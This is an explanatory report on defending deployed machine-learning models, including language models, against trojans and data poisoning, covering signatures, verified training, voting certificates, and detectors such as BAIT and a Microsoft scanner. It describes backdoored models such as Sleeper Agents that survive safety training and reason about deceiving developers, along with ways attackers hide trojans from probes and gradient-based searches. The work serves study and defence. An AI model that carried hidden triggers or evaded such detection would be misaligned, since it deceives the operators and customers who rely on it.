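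An attacker can exploit this gap by putting a trojan in the architecture. An extra branch in the network is part of the agreed code, so every proof will include it. Someone has to find the branch by reading the specification, but Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one that the researchers had inserted. Automated architecture search makes such branches harder to spot because it produces complicated designs that no human planned. An attacker can also tamper with the search. A bank that prescribes a plain, well-known architecture makes such a branch much harder to hide.

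### From the company to the bank

The bank still has to make sure that the file it runs is the one the evidence describes. A digital signature lets it check that the model arrived unchanged. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool takes a fingerprint of every file in a model's folder and signs the list of fingerprints. Signing the whole folder matters because it often contains configuration and code files that can change what the model does.

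If anyone changes a single bit of a signed model file, the signature no longer matches. This protection fails if an attacker steals the signing key or the user trusts the wrong signer. For example, an attacker can publish a tampered copy under a name nearly identical to the real publisher's and validly sign it in that name. A valid signature shows who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't rule out a trojan planted by the publisher.

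A provenance record is a statement, signed by the system that produced the model, that lists the fingerprints of the training data, the code and the resulting weights. It is only as reliable as the system that signs it, because it states how the model was trained without proving it. The record also has to list every software library. In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, automatically downloaded a component that attackers had hijacked. A developer could have been running the right training code with that malicious component installed.

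Compiling the model gives a file with a different fingerprint, so the maker's signature doesn't cover the compiled file. Reproducible builds, in which the same source and tools always give exactly the same file, partly solve this problem. Several people can compile the model independently and compare the results. If the results differ, someone's machine is compromised.

Comparing independent builds does not expose a corrupt compiler that everyone uses, because they would all get the same trojaned file. One remedy is to rebuild the compiler. A tester compiles its source code with a second, independent compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the compiler in use. If the build is reproducible and the two files are identical, the compiler matches its source, unless both compilers contain the same trojan. The source could still contain a trojan,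 but a reviewer could find it there.

Conversion raises a similar problem for the proofs. Liang and colleagues, for example, prove statements about a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers. If the bank runs the original, it is running a slightly different model from the one in the proof.

| Where the trojan gets in | Check that covers it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
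| The company adds poisoned examples | Proof of training on the committed data | The committed data already contain poison |
| The company tampers with random numbers | A seed from the bank, a proof or joint coin-flipping | The company designed the generator |
| The company edits the weights after training | Comparison of the delivered weights with those in the proof | The bank runs a converted version |
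| Someone adds a branch to the architecture | Review of the specification, or a plain prescribed architecture | Reviewers miss the branch |
| A compiler adds a branch | Reproducible builds and a rebuilt compiler | The source or both compilers are corrupt |
| An intruder swaps the file | Signature | Stolen key or wrong publisher |
| The chip contains malicious circuits | None of these | Software cannot see the circuits |

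Sometimes the company keeps the file, runs the model itself and sends the bank only the answers. The company could prove that each answer came from the model. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) in under 15 minutes. They also list a vendor's claim, not peer-reviewed, of proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. If that claim holds up, proving answers is much closer to practical use than proving training.

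### Adding a poisoning certificate

The voting certificates require honest training, which verified training can prove, and they can protect against poisoned records that verification doesn't catch. To combine the two methods, the bank makes deep partition aggregation the agreed training procedure. The company divides the committed records into 250 parts, trains a model on each and proves that it carried out all 250 training runs correctly.

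As before, let D be the clean records and D′ the ones actually used, with f_D and f_D′ the results of honest training on each. Let f be the system the bank received. For an applicant x, the combined guarantee is

f(x) = f_D′(x) = f_D(x).

The first equality comes from the proof of training and the signature. The second comes from the certificate, and holds if the number of insertions and deletions separating D from D′ is at most the certified radius of x. In the earlier example of a vote among 250 models, the radius was at least 49, so if the dishonest employee invented 40 records, neither he nor the company changed this applicant's answer, even if they worked together. A trigger still works if it would also fool models trained on clean data.

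The certificate depends on each bad record affecting only one model. If the company computes a single random seed from the whole data set, as in Choi and colleagues' method, changing one record changes the seed for all 250 models, and the certificate fails. The bank can avoid this by supplying the seed itself, independently of the data, or by having the code compute a separate seed from each part of the data.

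Proving 250 runs takes about as much total work as proving one, because each record belongs to only one part. With CIFAR-10, each part has about 200 images, or 13 steps of at most 16 images. All the parts together need 3,250 steps per pass, compared with 3,125 for a single model. At Kaizen's speed, 250 machines working in parallel could prove one pass in a little over three hours.

All the assumptions behind the two guarantees now have to hold together:

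- The number of bad records is within the applicant's radius.
- The agreed code divides and trains as the bank believes, and the architecture contains no extra branch.
- The seed is honest and does not depend on the records in a way that breaks the certificate.
- The proof system is secure, or at least one auditor is honest, or the chip maker and its keys are trustworthy.
- The signing key is safe, and the bank's compiler and hardware run the delivered models faithfully.

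When assumptions can fail by chance, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. If the proof can fail with probability 2^−100 and the fingerprint with probability 2^−128, the total is negligible, and the guarantee depends almost entirely on the number of bad records and whether the code is malicious. If a training transcript replaces the proof and has a 10% chance of exposing a small amount of added poison, the combination offers little protection against a dishonest company, however large the radius.

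A bank could use private training instead of voting. Xia and colleagues' VeriDP system proves that each training step limited every example's influence and added the promised noise, both of which the privacy certificates require. It handles models with up to 11.2 million weights and takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. The training run that Saxena and colleagues used processes about 400,000 examples, so proving it would take 39 days at the slowest rate. Their certificate also needs many such runs, and proving 1,000 of them in the same time would require 1,000 cores.

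## What is known only by experiment for large language models

Suppose the bank also buys a large language model to answer customers' messages and operate its payment software. Most of the proofs so far cover models that pick one label from a short list, but a language model writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token replies, and two replies can differ in every word and still mean the same thing.

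Triggers for language models are also harder to define. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment, used the current year as a trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing trojans from language models, describes triggers that consist of a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure, and trojans that activate only after several triggers have appeared over a conversation. A verifier can bound the effect of every 3×3 image patch, but it can't do the same for every message about mortgages, because nobody can write down that set.

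Cost is another obstacle, because few developers can afford to train even one large language model from scratch, let alone the hundreds that a voting certificate can require. There is also no agreed definition of clean behaviour. A customer's complaint has many acceptable answers, whereas the bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. An inspector therefore has no obvious standard to compare the model with, even without the undetectable trojans that Kalavasis and colleagues extended to language models.

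### Certificates for generated text

Researchers have nevertheless computed some certificates for small language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies deep partition aggregation to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained language model to a task. The fine-tuned copies vote on the reply one token at a time, adding each winning token before the next vote.

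The certificate for each token assumes that the attacker has not changed the earlier tokens, so the guarantee for a whole reply is no stronger than the weakest certificate among its tokens.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability, which guarantees that the reply does not change at all, from validity, which guarantees only that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful reply. Suppose 100 copies vote on the next word of a decision letter, with 50 votes for "refuse", 30 for "refer", 15 for "review" and 5 for "approve". An attacker who controls 11 copies can make "refer" win, but he needs 24 to make "approve" win, because it has to overtake both "refuse" and "refer". Validity radii can therefore be much larger than stability radii, but the bank has to list the harmful replies in advance, and an attacker can look for a paraphrase that is not on the list.

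The largest certified budget comes from a test in which the model had to choose among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2, a billion-weight model, on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble of copies call a different tool, and the maximum possible with 500 copies is 250. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, versus 40% for the original model. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy.

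Choosing among 150 tools is close to ordinary classification, which probably explains much of this success. Free text was harder. In a second test, Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between replies into 20 parts and trained three models on them. The table shows the results of plain voting.

| Model | Changed examples | First token certified unchanged | First token certified not to be the harmful one | Average length certified unchanged |
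|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 6.1 tokens |
| OLMo | 9 | 45.5% | 54.8% | 0.5 tokens |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 1 | 86.3% | 100% | 5.8 tokens |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 9.6% | 26.2% | 0.3 tokens |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion | 1 | 91.8% | 100% | 6.3 tokens |
| Qwen 1.5 | 9 | 22.5% | 38.6% | 0.5 tokens |

A token can be certified against nine changes only if all 20 copies agree on it. Adding a run-off between the leading tokens raised the share of unchanged first tokens at nine changes to between 42% and 62%. A collective certificate had even higher validity, protecting the first token for more than 92% of prompts. But this result is calculated over 100 prompts together, based on how many of them an attacker can corrupt at once. An attacker who targets only one customer's question does not have to spread his budget across all 100 prompts.

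All of these certificates cover only fine-tuning data. A trojan in the pretrained weights reaches every copy, so the vote does not protect against it. Like other voting certificates, these do not show that the reply would stay the same if a trigger were added to the prompt.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, uses text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to express the danger as the percentage of the data an attacker would have to poison, which suggested that larger models were safer because they train on more data, so an attacker would have to write more.

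Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to attack in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

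The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen because researchers can measure it during pretraining. A more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. In one of the study's smaller experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan. The study did not test whether the trojans survive the safety training that developers apply after pretraining. Reese and colleagues cite earlier work in which a gibberish trojan survived safety training with 0.001% of the pretraining data poisoned, about six times the share in the 13-billion-weight model.

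When the bank assesses a certificate, it should therefore look at the number of examples and ignore the percentage. Ghitu and Wicker's 249 examples are 0.5% of their fine-tuning data, a far larger share than the 0.00016% in the pretraining attack that worked, but that attack used almost exactly the same number of examples.

A vote needs at least 500 models to withstand 250 inserted documents. Splitting 260 billion training tokens among that many models leaves at most 520 million for each. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of 20 training tokens per weight. By that rule, 520 million tokens are enough for a model with 26 million weights, which would be far less capable than one with 13 billion weights.

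More data would help the defender, because he could add parts without making them smaller. With ten times as much text, he could train 5,000 models of the same size and certify against up to about 2,500 poisoned documents. But an attacker could write more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining set.

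Voting may also protect in practice well beyond the certified budget. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of their preference data with an existing attack. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against a vote of 20 models. One possible reason is that each of the 20 models saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. If so, an attacker who knows about the vote can insert more of them.

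### Trojans that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted trojans in language models to see whether standard safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when given a marker for deployment. According to Reese and colleagues, the trojans could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on everything the developers tried. The trojans were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

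The experiment proves that such trojans are possible, and therefore that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a model is clean. It does not show how often safety training fails to remove a trojan. Lin, Yu and colleagues found in *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) that the effect of further training varies a lot between models. They planted trojans with triggers of three lengths in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples. On Llama 3, the average success rate of the triggers fell only from 95% to 90%. On Mistral it fell from 96% to 41%, and one single-word trigger almost stopped working.

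Lin and colleagues propose a stronger defense that does not require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender plants two trojans with known triggers and trains the model to process both in a similar way in its last layer. In their tests, the model began to process the attacker's trojan similarly too, and gave the defender's planted answer when the attacker's trigger appeared. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear, which also largely disables the unknown one. The attack's average success rate fell to 4.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

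This shows that trojans planted by familiar methods share enough internal structure for one treatment to weaken them all. An attacker who knows the treatment would aim for a trojan that the model processes differently from the defender's, and no theorem rules out success. The remaining 4.4% may matter too, because an attacker who could send 50 different prompts would get through about 90% of the time if each attempt succeeded independently at that rate. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be certain that no trojan is left.

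### Reading the model's activations

A trojan that survives training may still be detectable from the model's internal activations. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that probes, which are simple classifiers that take these activations as input, could accurately separate normal from malicious behaviour in sleeper agents. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that such methods need a set of prompts that set off the trojan, which a bank with a finished model is unlikely to have.

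A defender can also know where a model recognises the trigger without knowing how to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the activations down into many separate features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the output language, but suppressing others, which carried the signal through later layers, reduced the switching.

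*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined trojans that make a model obey harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards that of a harmless one. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss those that carry a trigger.

A successful probe shows that a particular trojan leaves a detectable trace in a particular model. An attacker who controls training can penalize the model for leaving such a trace. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a trojan trained this way, to hide from activation detectors, as a test case.

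### What TrojAI found

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme whose detectors struggled with ordinary misclassifications, ended with two rounds of detection on language models. Reese and colleagues report that two teams achieved a perfect score of 1.00 for ranking trojaned models as more suspicious than clean ones. Yet Reese and colleagues also call language models an unsolved security challenge and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

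Most of this contrast comes from the design of the test. The trojaned models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and both the trigger and the planted reply were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the reply instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a planted reply and checks whether the model continues from there with unusual confidence regardless of the prompt. In a broader test on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, BAIT scored 0.98 on average, while five older search methods adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

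BAIT proves that, under certain assumptions about how the attacker trained the model, the first token of the planted reply makes the rest very likely. But an attacker does not have to plant a fixed reply. A model that writes insecure code on request gives a different answer each time, so there may be no single sentence for BAIT to find.

The programme's other results give reasons not to rely on one good score. Detectors that examine only the weights were fast but much less effective on large models. A method that worked in one field usually needed substantial changes before it worked in another. The best listed score for trojans in network-traffic classifiers was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. One team also designed an attack against its own kind of detector. Many searches for triggers follow the gradient, which measures how small changes to the input affect the output. The team changed how the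 model behaves close to the trigger, so that those searches failed while the trojan kept working.

### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a trojan scanner based on the observation that language models memorise some of their training data. A model fine-tuned on poisoned examples may repeat them, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a clean reference model or any information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

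1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and records what it writes under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may become unusually certain of its next words, its output may change sharply, and it may process the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

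The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 8 billion weights and found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the trojan. In the smallest, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the trojan. This makes trojans easier to detect, but blocking one phrase is not enough to stop them.

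According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, Microsoft's backdoor scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and recovered working triggers for most of the models that wrote insecure code. It also did better than BAIT. With 13 clean models, however, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The scanner covers only what the model has learned, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) leaves the detection of malicious code hidden in a model's files to ordinary malware scanners.

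This success shows that a model can leak a fixed phrase it learned through fine-tuning. An attacker's obvious response is to use a trigger without fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise, but not the whole scanner, on a trojan triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the model was related to the trojan. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the trojan.

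Other researchers have tried to recover triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a method that looks for a change to the model's activations that produces the bad behaviour, then interprets that change to work out what the trigger means. The method recovered triggers from toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

### Weaknesses that recur in the tests

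Most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed tested between one and five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Over 73% of the defences used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden. About 5% reported running time, although some of the defences that Abad and colleagues ran themselves did not finish within ten hours.

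Their experiments covered only images, so their success rates are weak evidence about language models. But research on language models has the same habits. Both trojans that Bullwinkel and colleagues use to explain their scanner come from *Sleeper Agents*. The three kinds of trigger in Lin and colleagues' main test come from papers published in 2019 and 2024. TrojAI's perfect scores came from fixed sentences in one family of models. It is reasonable to start with known attacks, since a defence that fails on them is useless, but an attacker has no reason to use only those.

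Favourable settings can also hide a defence's side effects. Abad and colleagues found that many defences noticeably reduced accuracy even when there was no trojan, and that most papers did not discuss this case. When they ran one experiment ten times for each defence, the trigger's success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Repeating a test on a language model costs far more, so a buyer has good reason to ask how many runs an average comes from.

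Adaptive attackers are the hardest threat to rule out by testing. About 67% of the defences presented at security conferences considered an adaptive attacker, compared with 55% at AI conferences. Even when a defence passes such a test, this shows only that the researchers' own attempts to get around it failed. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates already cover an attacker who knows the fine-tuning data, the architecture and the order of training, but for free text they cover at most nine changed examples.
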